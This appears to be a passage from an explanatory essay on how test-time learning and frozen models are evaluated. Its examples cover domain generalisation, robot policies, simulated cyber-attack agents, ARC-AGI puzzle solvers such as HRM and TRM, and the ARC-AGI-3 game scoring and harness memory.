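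The same problem affects models that never adapt. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they held out one domain at a time for testing. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each learning algorithm and selected the best in several ways. One used held-out images from the training domains. Another, which they call an oracle, used labelled images from the test domain.

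With settings chosen on the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and a specialised algorithm called IRM averaged 66.0%. With the oracle, IRM scored higher than ordinary training, at 69.2% against 68.9%. No network trained on the test domain in either case.

The reversal comes entirely from one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. The oracle raised IRM's accuracy on it from 51.8% to 70.2%. Ordinary training stayed ahead on average across the other six datasets under both rules. Access to the test domain can therefore change a ranking by helping one algorithm on a single dataset.

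Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark. They ask researchers to label such results and limit access to the test domain. They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. The same concern applies to choosing an augmentation. On video backgrounds, SODA averaged 583 with the random filter and 810 with blended photographs. A researcher who used those scores to choose between them would gain 227 points from the test, even with a frozen policy. Hansen and Wang avoid this problem by reporting both versions.

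### Robot policies in 2026

Recent work applies test-time learning to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Several papers address the risk that a bad update will spoil later actions. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps each proposed update separate from the working policy and adopts it only if later camera images support it. On one simulated robot, this raised success by 3.2 points over a simpler adapting method. That figure does not measure the gain over a frozen policy, and results on a second robot varied by task.

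Other methods receive more information than PAD did. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy with a reward for step-by-step progress on the task. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the weights fixed but carries past actions and rewards from one episode to the next, as RL² does. A policy called "frozen" may still be adapted at test time, as in *RoboAda* (2026), which uses the word for robot policies that it adapts to changes in physics.

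A policy can also practise before the scored runs. In *Juno* (2026), it collects attempts in the new environment, adapts to them offline, and then stays frozen during scoring. On a real arm with 40 practice attempts per condition, success rose from 40% to 65% under camera noise and from 55% to 70% under changing light. The arm was scored only after those 40 attempts in the same conditions, whereas PAD's scores include the policy's first moments in the new environment. In simulation, *Juno* gained 4.2 points even when the environment did not change, so some of the gain on the real arm may come from extra training rather than from adjusting to noise or light. Testing a policy that was trained on 40 more attempts in its original environment and then frozen would help to separate the two.

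*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) shows one way to prepare two competing robot systems equally. It gives both the same calibration and hardware adjustments, tunes neither to particular objects or tasks, and changes neither during the physical test.

In their October 2026 survey of robotics, Gao and colleagues advise researchers to report what access a method had to the target environment, how long its updates persist, and the costs of human intervention, resets, maintenance and learning. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges*, a survey from the same month, also recommends reporting losses as well as gains, over a stated range of tasks and length of time. Testing a robot only on its latest task cannot show whether it has forgotten earlier ones.

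*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) follows much of this advice. Its agents have fixed model weights but can revise their code, tools and notes between physical attempts. The benchmark scores the first attempt separately, allows up to 17 further rounds, and counts the physical steps used. Because each run stops at the first success, more rounds would raise an agent's score even if it only retried. To check for this, the researchers clear the agent's saved files and see whether it does worse. They also freeze the files and test the agent on unseen layouts to see whether the files help beyond the layout where it practised.

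## Simulated computer networks with changed layouts

Network simulators let researchers change one thing at a time, which makes failures easier to explain than those of a robot in a new room, where many things can differ at once. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) changed only the machines' addresses. Their agents play the attacker in a small company network, as security staff do when they test their own defences.

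The network has two groups of five machines. In each episode, the agent starts on a random machine in one group, sees only what it has discovered so far, and wins if it retrieves a particular piece of data within 100 steps. Six versions of the network share the same connections, firewall rules and rewards but have different addresses. The researchers trained agents on five versions and tested them on the sixth. Because only the addresses differ, an agent that ignored them would find nothing new in the sixth network.

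### Which agents may learn on the sixth network

Only two of the agents, MAML and Reptile, update their weights on the test network. Each plays 150 support episodes there, in three batches of 50 with an update after each batch. The researchers then fix the weights and score each agent on 350 query episodes on the same network. For MAML, the starting machine and the goal vary between episodes, so memorising one route wouldn't be enough.

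The other agents are frozen. DQN and DDQN are ordinary reinforcement learning agents that estimate the future reward of each possible action. DQN describes each action with 12 numbers, such as how many services the target machine runs, and none is an address. DDQN uses a language model to convert a full text description, including addresses, into numbers. The "conceptual" agent uses hand-written rules to replace each address with a description of the machine's role, and learns which actions work for those descriptions.

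ReAct prompts a large language model to reason about the network in words. The model is given its last ten actions but keeps nothing between episodes. LLM-BERT uses the same language model for reasoning, then chooses actions with smaller models trained on records of ReAct's play on the five training networks.

| Agent | Learns on the test network? | Training episodes | Wins on the sixth network (%) |
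|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no | none | 6.0 |
| DQN, two versions | no | 5,000 | 2.1 and 3.1 |
| DDQN | no | not stated | 0 |
| Conceptual | no | 331,000 | 65.5 |
| ReAct | no | none | 95.1 |
| LLM-BERT | no | trained on ReAct's records | 51.6 |
| Reptile | yes | 100,000 | 2.8 |
| MAML | yes | 100,000 | 40.0 |

The conceptual agent averaged 65.53%, with a standard deviation of 4.77 points over 100 random seeds, all used to test the same trained policy. When several machines fit a description, the agent typically picks one at random. The small spread shows that its score didn't depend on lucky picks, but not that a separately trained agent would do as well. All the scores also come from a single new set of addresses.

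ReAct won 250 of 263 episodes, which the paper reports as a win rate of 95% ± 22. Each episode is either a win or a loss, so any agent that wins 95% of them has a spread of about 22 points between single episodes. The paper suggests that the large spread reflects sensitivity to chance, but the spread follows from the win rate alone. The uncertainty in the average is only about 1.3 points.

LLM-BERT shows the effect of new addresses most clearly, because the same frozen agent played on a training network and on the sixth. The new addresses hardly changed its win rate, which was 52.2% on the training network and 51.6% on the sixth, but they raised the average length of its wins from 13 steps to 29.

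### Win rates with learning on and off

Ondřej and colleagues plot two win rates for the conceptual agent during training. They measured the first by pausing training at intervals, freezing the policy, and running separate evaluation episodes. The second comes from the training episodes, while the agent was still learning.

An agent's average training score can differ from its frozen-policy score even on the same network. During training, the agent takes some random actions to explore. Suppose it does this on 5% of its steps, and any random action ruins a 20-step attempt. A perfect policy would then win only 36% of its training episodes (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), but it would win every episode when frozen. The gap would be smaller in this network game, where a random action often wastes only a step. A training average also includes results from earlier, usually worse, versions of the policy.

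Freezing can lower the win rate too. A policy that never learns or explores may repeat a useless action until time runs out, whereas a random action or an update could break the loop. DQN's results fit this explanation. When its two versions were tested on the same unchanged network they had trained on, with learning and exploration switched off, their win rates fell from 47.6% to 25.2% and from 51.5% to 35.4%.

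DQN's poor score on the sixth network is weak evidence about the effect of changing addresses. The paper reports an average drop of 28 points, but this figure compares agents trained and tested on one network with agents trained on five and tested on the sixth. A DQN agent trained on all five did about as badly on a network it already knew as on the new one. Its inputs contain no addresses, so it makes sense that changing them made little difference.

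DDQN is a better example of a policy that depends on labels. Its language model produced very different numbers for the same situations when the addresses changed. The size of its drop in performance is uncertain because the paper reports its win rate on training networks as 100% in one place and 0% in another.

The researchers stopped training the conceptual agent once its frozen win rate reached 95%. Four of five runs did so, and the researchers stopped the fifth at 230,000 episodes. A run can reach the threshold partly by chance, so the difference between 95% and 65.5% probably overstates how much the agent's win rate fell on the new network.

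Atari researchers also had to choose whether to let agents learn during evaluation. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the first results on these games came from agents that had finished training and no longer learned, so the results didn't show how quickly the agents had improved. Others later proposed scoring agents by their average performance during training. In many tests with learning switched off, agents still took random actions, so an evaluator needs to report separately whether the agent could learn and whether it explored.

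### What the updates added

DQN and MAML receive the same 12 inputs, and Ondřej and colleagues say the key distinction between them is that only MAML may learn on the test network. However, the gap of about 37 points between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of test-time learning, because MAML also had 20 times as many training episodes and learned by a different method. MAML is also less likely to get stuck, because it samples its actions from a probability distribution, while the frozen DQN always takes the action it rates highest.

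Being allowed to learn on the sixth network did not guarantee good results. Reptile won less often than random choice, even though it had the same inputs, number of training episodes and practice on that network as MAML.

The paper doesn't report MAML's win rate on the sixth network before its updates, so it is unclear how much of the 40% came from earlier training and how much from learning on that network. Since MAML's inputs contain no addresses, its starting policy might already have worked fairly well. Running the query episodes with the original weights would measure this, and fine-tuning DQN on the same 150 support episodes would show whether an ordinary agent improves as much.

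MAML's win rate also excludes the 150 support episodes it used for practice. If it had lost all of them, its win rate over the full 500 episodes would be 28%. The conceptual agent had no practice on the sixth network and still won more often than MAML, so access to that network cannot explain its lead. The lead might come from its hand-written rules or its longer training.

ReAct's lead over the conceptual agent is evidence that it works better as a complete system when first placed in a new network. It doesn't show which agent transfers more from the five training networks, because ReAct never trained on them. Its language model also has general knowledge from pretraining that the conceptual agent lacks. Ondřej and colleagues similarly warn that they compared whole designs with different resources and privileges.

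Average rewards are even harder to compare because the conceptual agent uses its own reward scale, with 1,000 for a win and −100 for running out of time. At a 65.53% win rate, its average on that scale is 0.6553 × 1,000 − 0.3447 × 100 = 620.8. The paper's summary gives 62.0 for the conceptual agent, apparently this average divided by ten, and 63.9 for ReAct, so the two look nearly equal. The game itself gives 100 for a win and subtracts one point per step. On that scale, the conceptual agent would average slightly below zero.

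### Separate tests for arriving and adapting

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked separate questions about frozen and adapting agents. They used 20 virtual machines, each with one known security weakness, and tested how well an agent trained on one machine could handle others. Each test involves a single machine, so the changes, like the address changes in the first study, don't alter the connections between machines.

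The GAP method trains an agent on one machine, has a language model write plausible variations of that machine's configuration, and then trains the agent on these variations with MAML. The two baselines are PPO, an ordinary learning algorithm, and April, an earlier system from the group that developed GAP.

For the frozen test, the researchers made three new versions of each machine, keeping the original weakness but changing details such as the operating system version and the other software running. They measured the success rate on the new versions and the generalisation gap in average reward.

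In the adaptation test, the agent moved to a machine with a different weakness and trained there for another 500 episodes. The researchers recorded its learning curve, training time, and "jumpstart", meaning its reward when it first starts on the new machine.

| Method | Generalisation gap, same weakness | Success rate, same weakness (%) | Jumpstart, different weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | – | – | 47 |
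| PPO | 624 | 44 | 130 |
| April | 990 | 14 | 367 |
| GAP, five variations | 52 | 92 | 589 |

PPO did better than April in the frozen test, but April had the better jumpstart. Learning on the test machine can't explain the reversal, because the frozen test allows none and the jumpstart measures performance at the very start. The ranking probably reversed because the two tests involve different kinds of change. The frozen test changed the details around a familiar weakness, while the jumpstart was measured on an unfamiliar weakness.

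GAP did well in the frozen test even without MAML's updates, probably because all the variations of a machine share a weakness and one policy can suit them all. The baselines did not train on the variations, so the test doesn't show how much of GAP's success came from MAML and how much from more varied training. Training PPO on the same variations would separate the two effects.

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the survey that Zhou and colleagues follow, defines jumpstart as the agent's initial performance. Taylor and Stone defined it as the improvement in initial performance due to earlier training, which for GAP would be 589 − 47 = 542 rather than 589. We also can't tell from the 589 how often the agent succeeded, because it earns 1,000 for reaching the goal and 100 for finding useful information along the way.

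### How much of the saving is faster learning

Training for 500 episodes on the new machine took 4,045 seconds from scratch, 3,129 with April and 2,429 with GAP. Every method trained there for the same number of episodes, so the shorter times reflect earlier training.

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.99 between jumpstart and training time. The correlation rests on only four methods and may partly result from how training time is measured. If an episode ends when the agent succeeds, an agent that starts well finishes its early episodes sooner, even if it learns no faster afterwards. GAP and April converged at similar speeds, so GAP's 22% saving over April seems to come from its better start.

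These times leave out the earlier training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls this the "weak transfer" setting, as opposed to "strong transfer", which counts earlier training. Training on the first machine should take roughly 4,000 seconds, about as long as learning any other from scratch, plus the time for GAP's extra stages. GAP saves about 1,600 seconds on each new machine, so an operator would need at least three new machines to recover the initial training time.

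### Recognising a network or relearning it

The conceptual agent recognised a familiar structure under new labels. It didn't change during the test, so its wins had to come from what it already had. However, its designers had told it which labels to ignore, so they did part of the recognising. The MAML agent may have recognised the network, relearned it, or both. GAP's frozen test also shows an agent recognising a weakness in an altered setting. In GAP's adapting test, the jumpstart measures what carried over to a different weakness, and the rest of the learning curve shows what the agent still had to learn.

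Neither study shows how an agent would cope if the connections between machines changed. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) comes closer, using agents that defend a network. It trained a general agent on a network of 13 machines and tested it on seven versions with 10 to 16 machines, alongside a specialist trained on each version. The specialists show what training on the test network can achieve, but they also use a different type of neural network, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that training from the effect of the design. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) gave defending agents only the type of each machine and its relations to others, so that the agents need no retraining when someone adds or removes a machine.

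## ARC puzzles: training on the worked examples of the test tasks

Each ARC task comes with a few solved examples, whereas MAML had to play 150 practice episodes to learn anything about the sixth network. The solver is meant to work out the rule from these examples, so learning from the test task is part of the test. It is less clear how much learning from the test tasks should be allowed. Some systems train a neural network on the examples from all the test tasks at once, and the best-known of these cannot attempt a task it has not trained on.

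### A few solved pairs and a question

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as having two or more demonstration pairs, most often about three. Each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells, and each grid has at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. One rule turns every input into its output. The solver then receives a test input and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid.

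In an easy task, each example output might show only the largest shape from its input, painted red. The solver would have to do the same with a test input that has different shapes in different places. Every task has its own rule, so nobody can learn the answers in advance.

The demonstration pairs are a support set, and the test input is the query. A strict zero-shot score would mean little, because a test grid alone doesn't show which rule to apply. On ARC, a frozen solver reads the pairs but doesn't change its weights.

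ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, and hidden tasks that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses to check results. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private tasks. The semi-private tasks may have leaked because ARC Prize has sent them to companies' models over the internet. ARC Prize uses the private tasks to decide the winners of its competitions.

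### Training a language model on one puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started with a language model that they had fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. For each test task, their system then did the following:

1. It removed one demonstration pair and treated it as a question, with the other pairs as its worked examples. It repeated this for every pair, so a task with three pairs gave three small tasks with known answers.
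2. It made up to 250 training examples from these by reordering the pairs and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids.
3. It trained an adapter on the examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.
4. It gave the adapted model several transformed versions of the real task and reversed the transformation on each answer.
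5. It kept the three most common answers for each transformation, then submitted the two most common overall.

The next task got a new adapter, so nothing carried over. The correct test output does not enter the procedure at any point.

The scores below are for the 400 public evaluation tasks. An "8B" model has eight billion weights, and BARC is a system from another research group.

| System | Trains on the test task's pairs? | Tasks solved (%) |
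|---|---|---|
| 8B model fine-tuned by Akyürek and colleagues | no | 18.3 |
| The same model | yes | 47.1 |
| BARC's 8B model | yes, by BARC's method | 39.3 |
| BARC's 8B model | yes, by the new method | 53.0 |
| The same, combined with BARC's program-writing model | yes | 61.9 |
| Average person | – | 60.2 |

The first two rows show how much test-time training improved a single model's score. The better-known 53.0% was reached from a different starting model, so subtracting 18.3% from it would also attribute the gains from BARC's earlier training to test-time training. The 39.3% and 53.0% scores compare two ways of training on the same pairs.

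Even the gain from 18.3% to 47.1% may not come entirely from training, because the adapted model also used the transformations and voting in steps 4 and 5, which help by themselves. On a sample of 80 of the tasks, Akyürek and colleagues report 36% for their 8B model without test-time training, about twice its score on the full set. The sample may have been easier, or the untrained model may have used voting there. To isolate the effect of training, an evaluator would use the same transformations and voting for both versions.

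The researchers used the same sample to test which parts of the procedure mattered, this time with a model of one billion weights. The model solved 16 fewer tasks without the flips, rotations and recolourings, and 11 fewer when it trained on single pairs instead of small tasks with worked examples. Every version had the same demonstration pairs, so two systems with equal access to a test task can gain very different amounts from it.

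The ensemble that had scored 61.9% on public tasks solved 47.5% of ARC Prize's hidden tasks. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden tasks differ more from the training material. They also acknowledge that they chose settings such as the learning rate using their sample of 80 public evaluation tasks, and that the underlying Llama model's original training data may have included the public tasks. Either could have inflated the public score, and both are separate from training on the demonstration pairs, which the system did in both tests.

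### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's 41%

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights. Its main claim was that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only 1,000 tasks. The network combines a slow "planning" module with a fast "working" module, a design inspired by the brain, and in its paper Sapient credited the model's performance mainly to this hierarchy.

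ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that, in an independent test, HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 score was nine points lower than on the public tasks. ARC Prize considered this drop on the high side of normal variation, since nobody had matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the hidden score is nearly 5 points. If the designers had tuned HRM to the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected a hidden score of about 10% or less.

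ARC Prize then looked for the source of the 41%. The "1,000 training tasks" were really 960, made up of the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which HRM would be scored. HRM trained on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not on their test pairs.

ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks, which a reader would normally think of as the training set, and trained HRM only on the evaluation tasks. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its score with all the tasks included.

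HRM's hierarchy contributed little. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning and with less computation. Vakde later reached a similar score with a small transformer and much the same training scheme (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*).

A more important part of HRM was a loop that feeds the network's answer back in for revision. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass.

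### Why HRM cannot attempt a new task

The 8B language model reads the demonstration pairs each time it answers, whereas HRM receives only a single input grid and an identifier, a code for the task and for the flip, rotation or recolouring applied to it. During training, HRM learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each identifier, and this embedding has to encode which rule to apply.

If D is the set of demonstration pairs for a task and x is the test input, the three kinds of solver compute:

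- frozen language model: f(x, D; θ)
- language model with test-time training: f(x, D; θ + Δ_D)
- HRM: g(x, e; φ)

Here θ is the language model's original weights and Δ_D is the adapter trained on D. HRM's weights φ and the embedding e both come from training on the pairs. D does not appear in the third formula, so HRM can use a new task's pairs only by training on them. A new puzzle has no trained embedding, and without one the network has no information about which transformation to apply to the grid.

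HRM scored 32% on the hidden tasks, but it could attempt them only after training on their demonstration pairs. ARC Prize notes that training and answering took place in one run, which lasted over nine hours and cost $148.50. The score shows that HRM's training procedure works on tasks its designers had never seen, but there is no score for a finished network on unfamiliar tasks.

HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had tried supplying the pairs as input. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that identifiers worked much better on a collection as small as ARC. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

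### The Tiny Recursive Model without its identifiers

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simpler successor to HRM and has seven million weights. Chollet and colleagues report scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when TRM receives the wrong identifier. They ran a trained copy released by ARC Prize on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

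| Identifier | Votes per task | Tasks solved with one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 40.00 |
| Correct | 1 | 29.25 |
| Blank | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1,000 | 0.00 |

Any solver would fail this test, so TRM's fall from 40% to zero is not damning. TRM receives the rule only through the identifier, so with a blank identifier it has a grid and no examples. A person who saw only the test grid would do no better, and Akyürek and colleagues' language model also scored zero on ARC without the example pairs. A random identifier is worse than a blank one because it refers to some other rule.

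The experiment establishes where TRM stores what it learned from the pairs. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the embedding works like a key that retrieves a small program for one puzzle, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they looked only at inputs and outputs and tested only one trained copy. If they are right, "seven million weights" understates the system's size, since a good part of what it learned is stored in the table of embeddings.

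Roye-Azar and colleagues don't regard the result as evidence of leaked labels, and they add that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training ones. This can only refer to the original split between training and evaluation tasks, because TRM solved 40% of the tasks when given the correct identifiers, and an identifier that had never been used in training would have given the network no information.

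### Leakage and generalisation are separate questions

ARC Prize says HRM's training involved no data leakage, because the network never saw the test pairs of the evaluation tasks. This seems right, because the benchmark gives the demonstration pairs to every solver, and HRM had to produce output grids that were not in its training data. A network that had only memorised the demonstration pairs would score close to zero. HRM generalised from about three examples of a rule to a new grid, which is what an ARC task requires.

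A critic can accept all of that and still object to how people read the score. "41% after 1,000 training tasks" suggests that the network studied some puzzles and then solved different ones. Training on the evaluation tasks, even without their answers, matters a great deal to that claim. ARC Prize's experiment supports the critic, since the 560 other tasks added only 10 points. Training HRM on only those 560 tasks and then testing it frozen on the evaluation tasks would test the claim directly, but the identifiers make this impossible.

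So the 41% is a legitimate ARC score but poor evidence of transfer from old puzzles to new ones. ARC Prize takes nearly the same view, classing HRM as test-time training without pretraining. ARC Prize also writes in its summary that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". That wording could easily mislead, because HRM stores a rule fitted to the demonstration pairs and still has to derive the solution to the test grid from it.

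The objection applies less to Akyürek and colleagues, because their model can attempt a new task before any test-time training, and they report how well it does. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) describes a smaller system that also trains in two separate stages. It treats the grids as images and trains from scratch on ARC data alone, then adapts to each new task through test-time training. Such a system can attempt a puzzle written after the first stage.

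### One puzzle or four hundred

HRM also differs from Akyürek and colleagues' system in how many tasks it learns from at once, which is easy to miss in the argument about leakage. Their adapter learns from the pairs of a single task, while HRM learns from the pairs of every test task together. At about three pairs per task, their adapter has three examples to learn from and HRM has around 1,200.

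The extra examples can help even though every task has its own rule, because the rules share ingredients such as symmetry, counting and filling in enclosed areas. A network can learn these from one test task and use them in another. As with the image classifiers that processed all their queries together, this advantage depends on receiving the test tasks as a batch, but here the worked examples are labelled.

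Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC has no such advantage. It starts a new network with random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. Training is a search for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a rule that explains all the pairs is shorter than the pairs themselves. The network has only 76,000 weights, and Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

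| System | Other training material | Test tasks trained together? | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | none | no | 21 |
| HRM, evaluation tasks only | none | yes | 31 |
| HRM | 560 other puzzles | yes | 41 |
| Vakde's transformer | public training puzzles | yes | 44 |
| Akyürek and colleagues' 8B model | text and artificial puzzles | no | 47.1 |

Among the first three rows, only the second and third form a controlled comparison, in which adding the remaining puzzles raises the score by 10 points. The first row, which uses only a puzzle's own pairs, is also 10 points below the second, but that difference need not come from joint training on the test tasks, because CompressARC and HRM are different networks with different training methods. Running HRM separately on each evaluation task would settle the question. ARC Prize didn't have time to do this, but guessed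 that the result would be close to CompressARC's 21%.

Akyürek and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, in which a single adapter trained jointly on all the test tasks solved 7 fewer of the 80 sampled puzzles than separate adapters did. They think the tasks interfered with one another, because every ARC puzzle has the same format and the model could not easily tell which rule to apply. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks in ordinary language, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Its instructions clearly distinguish the tasks, and some tasks are closely related, such as logic puzzles with three objects and with five. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a shared adapter is trained on the whole test set at once, rather than on tasks as they arrive one by one.

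HRM and Vakde's transformer avoid the interference by giving each puzzle its own embedding, which may be why joint training works for them. These embeddings also tie HRM to the puzzles it trained on.

Joint training can also be much cheaper. CompressARC takes 20 minutes per puzzle, so the 400 evaluation puzzles would take over five days on one GPU. Vakde trained one network on all the puzzles in an hour and a half, for 67 cents. Vakde compares the result only with models that do similar test-time training.

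### ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026

ARC Prize's competitions have never required frozen weights. Every top team in 2024 adapted its system to the test tasks in some way, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training for the winning scores in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks by combining test-time training with large amounts of artificial training data.

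The rules limit computation. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system built for the competition, gives the limit as four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours, to cover 240 tasks. This comes to 12 processor-minutes per task, which a team can use for training, searching for programs or longer reasoning. This adaptation budget is stated in advance and equal for everyone, but it doesn't count any training a team did beforehand.

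ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a 2026 target of 85% on the private tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed it in the results released on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen achieved this score on hidden tasks.

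Neither report identifies which winners updated their weights on the test tasks. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could mean adapting weights, programs or notes. The 91.25% alone is not evidence for or against training on the pairs, but the winning systems are open source, so their code should show which ones did this.

One highly ranked entry seems to have relied on writing programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final private ranking. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. One of the submissions loaded weights at start-up that Frieder had improved in advance by reinforcement learning.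 Frieder explicitly rules out weight training on the test tasks only for the ARC-AGI-3 games, but on ARC-AGI-2 the system also works on each puzzle by writing programs.

A program that an agent writes for one puzzle and then discards does the same job as a per-task adapter. Both are fitted to the demonstration pairs, and neither helps with the next puzzle. Chollet and colleagues therefore group them together as loops that use feedback to refine a solution to one task. A rule against weight updates would ban the adapter but allow the program.

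Small networks trained from scratch have also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, where TRM's reported score was 8% and CompressARC's 4%.

General-purpose language models now have the highest scores. In ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 20, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. All three score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The competition's hardware limits don't apply to these models, so their lead of a few points over Chen's offline system doesn't show that they use the demonstration pairs better.

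A model with fixed weights may still be familiar with a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning of such models depends on how well their training covered a subject, and that this has created new forms of benchmark contamination even when the test tasks stay private. HRM trained on 960 puzzles, and its critics know exactly which ones, while a large model may have trained on vast numbers of similar puzzles before the test.

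## ARC-AGI-3 games: fixed weights, different memory

The first two versions of ARC give the solver worked examples of each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games without examples, instructions or a stated goal, so an agent has to learn each game by playing it. The highest scores come from language models whose weights stay fixed. Such a model can learn during a game only if its harness lets it remember what it has found out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored over 35 points higher in one harness than in another, with the same weights and on the same games.

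### A score that counts every move

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the benchmark, describes a set of turn-based games. At each turn, the agent sees the game as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

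ARC Prize tried out each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed that level by how many actions they used, and takes the upper median as the human baseline (the third-best of five, for example). If h is this baseline and a is the number of actions the agent used, the agent's score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

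If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. The limit of 1.15 keeps an agent from earning unlimited credit by finding a shortcut.

Every move in the game counts against the agent's score, including moves it makes only to see what happens, but reasoning does not. Suppose an agent used 20 of its 40 actions on experiments and solved the level with the other 20. If it would have scored 100% without the experiments, it scores 25% with them. The human baseline also includes exploration, because it comes from people playing the game for the first time. An agent that already knows a game therefore has a large advantage. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

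Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40%.

Under these weights, an agent loses little of its score by exploring early if it remembers what it learned. Suppose a five-level game has a baseline of 20 actions per level. One agent spends 80 actions on the first level working out the rules, remembers them, and matches the baseline from then on. It scores (1 × 0.0625 + 14 × 1)/15 = 93.75%. A second agent forgets the rules after each level and needs 80 actions every time. It uses 400 actions, compared with the first agent's 160, and scores 6.25%.

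### What a model can remember between moves

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize said its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Software was still needed to select each model's input at each turn, and ARC Prize told models in the prompt that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The best score at the time was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a much longer game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to two features of the official harness. Sol reasons privately before each reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. It kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the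 history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 pictures. One public game has a level that takes about 50 actions, so even an efficient player would lose the record of its first moves before finishing.

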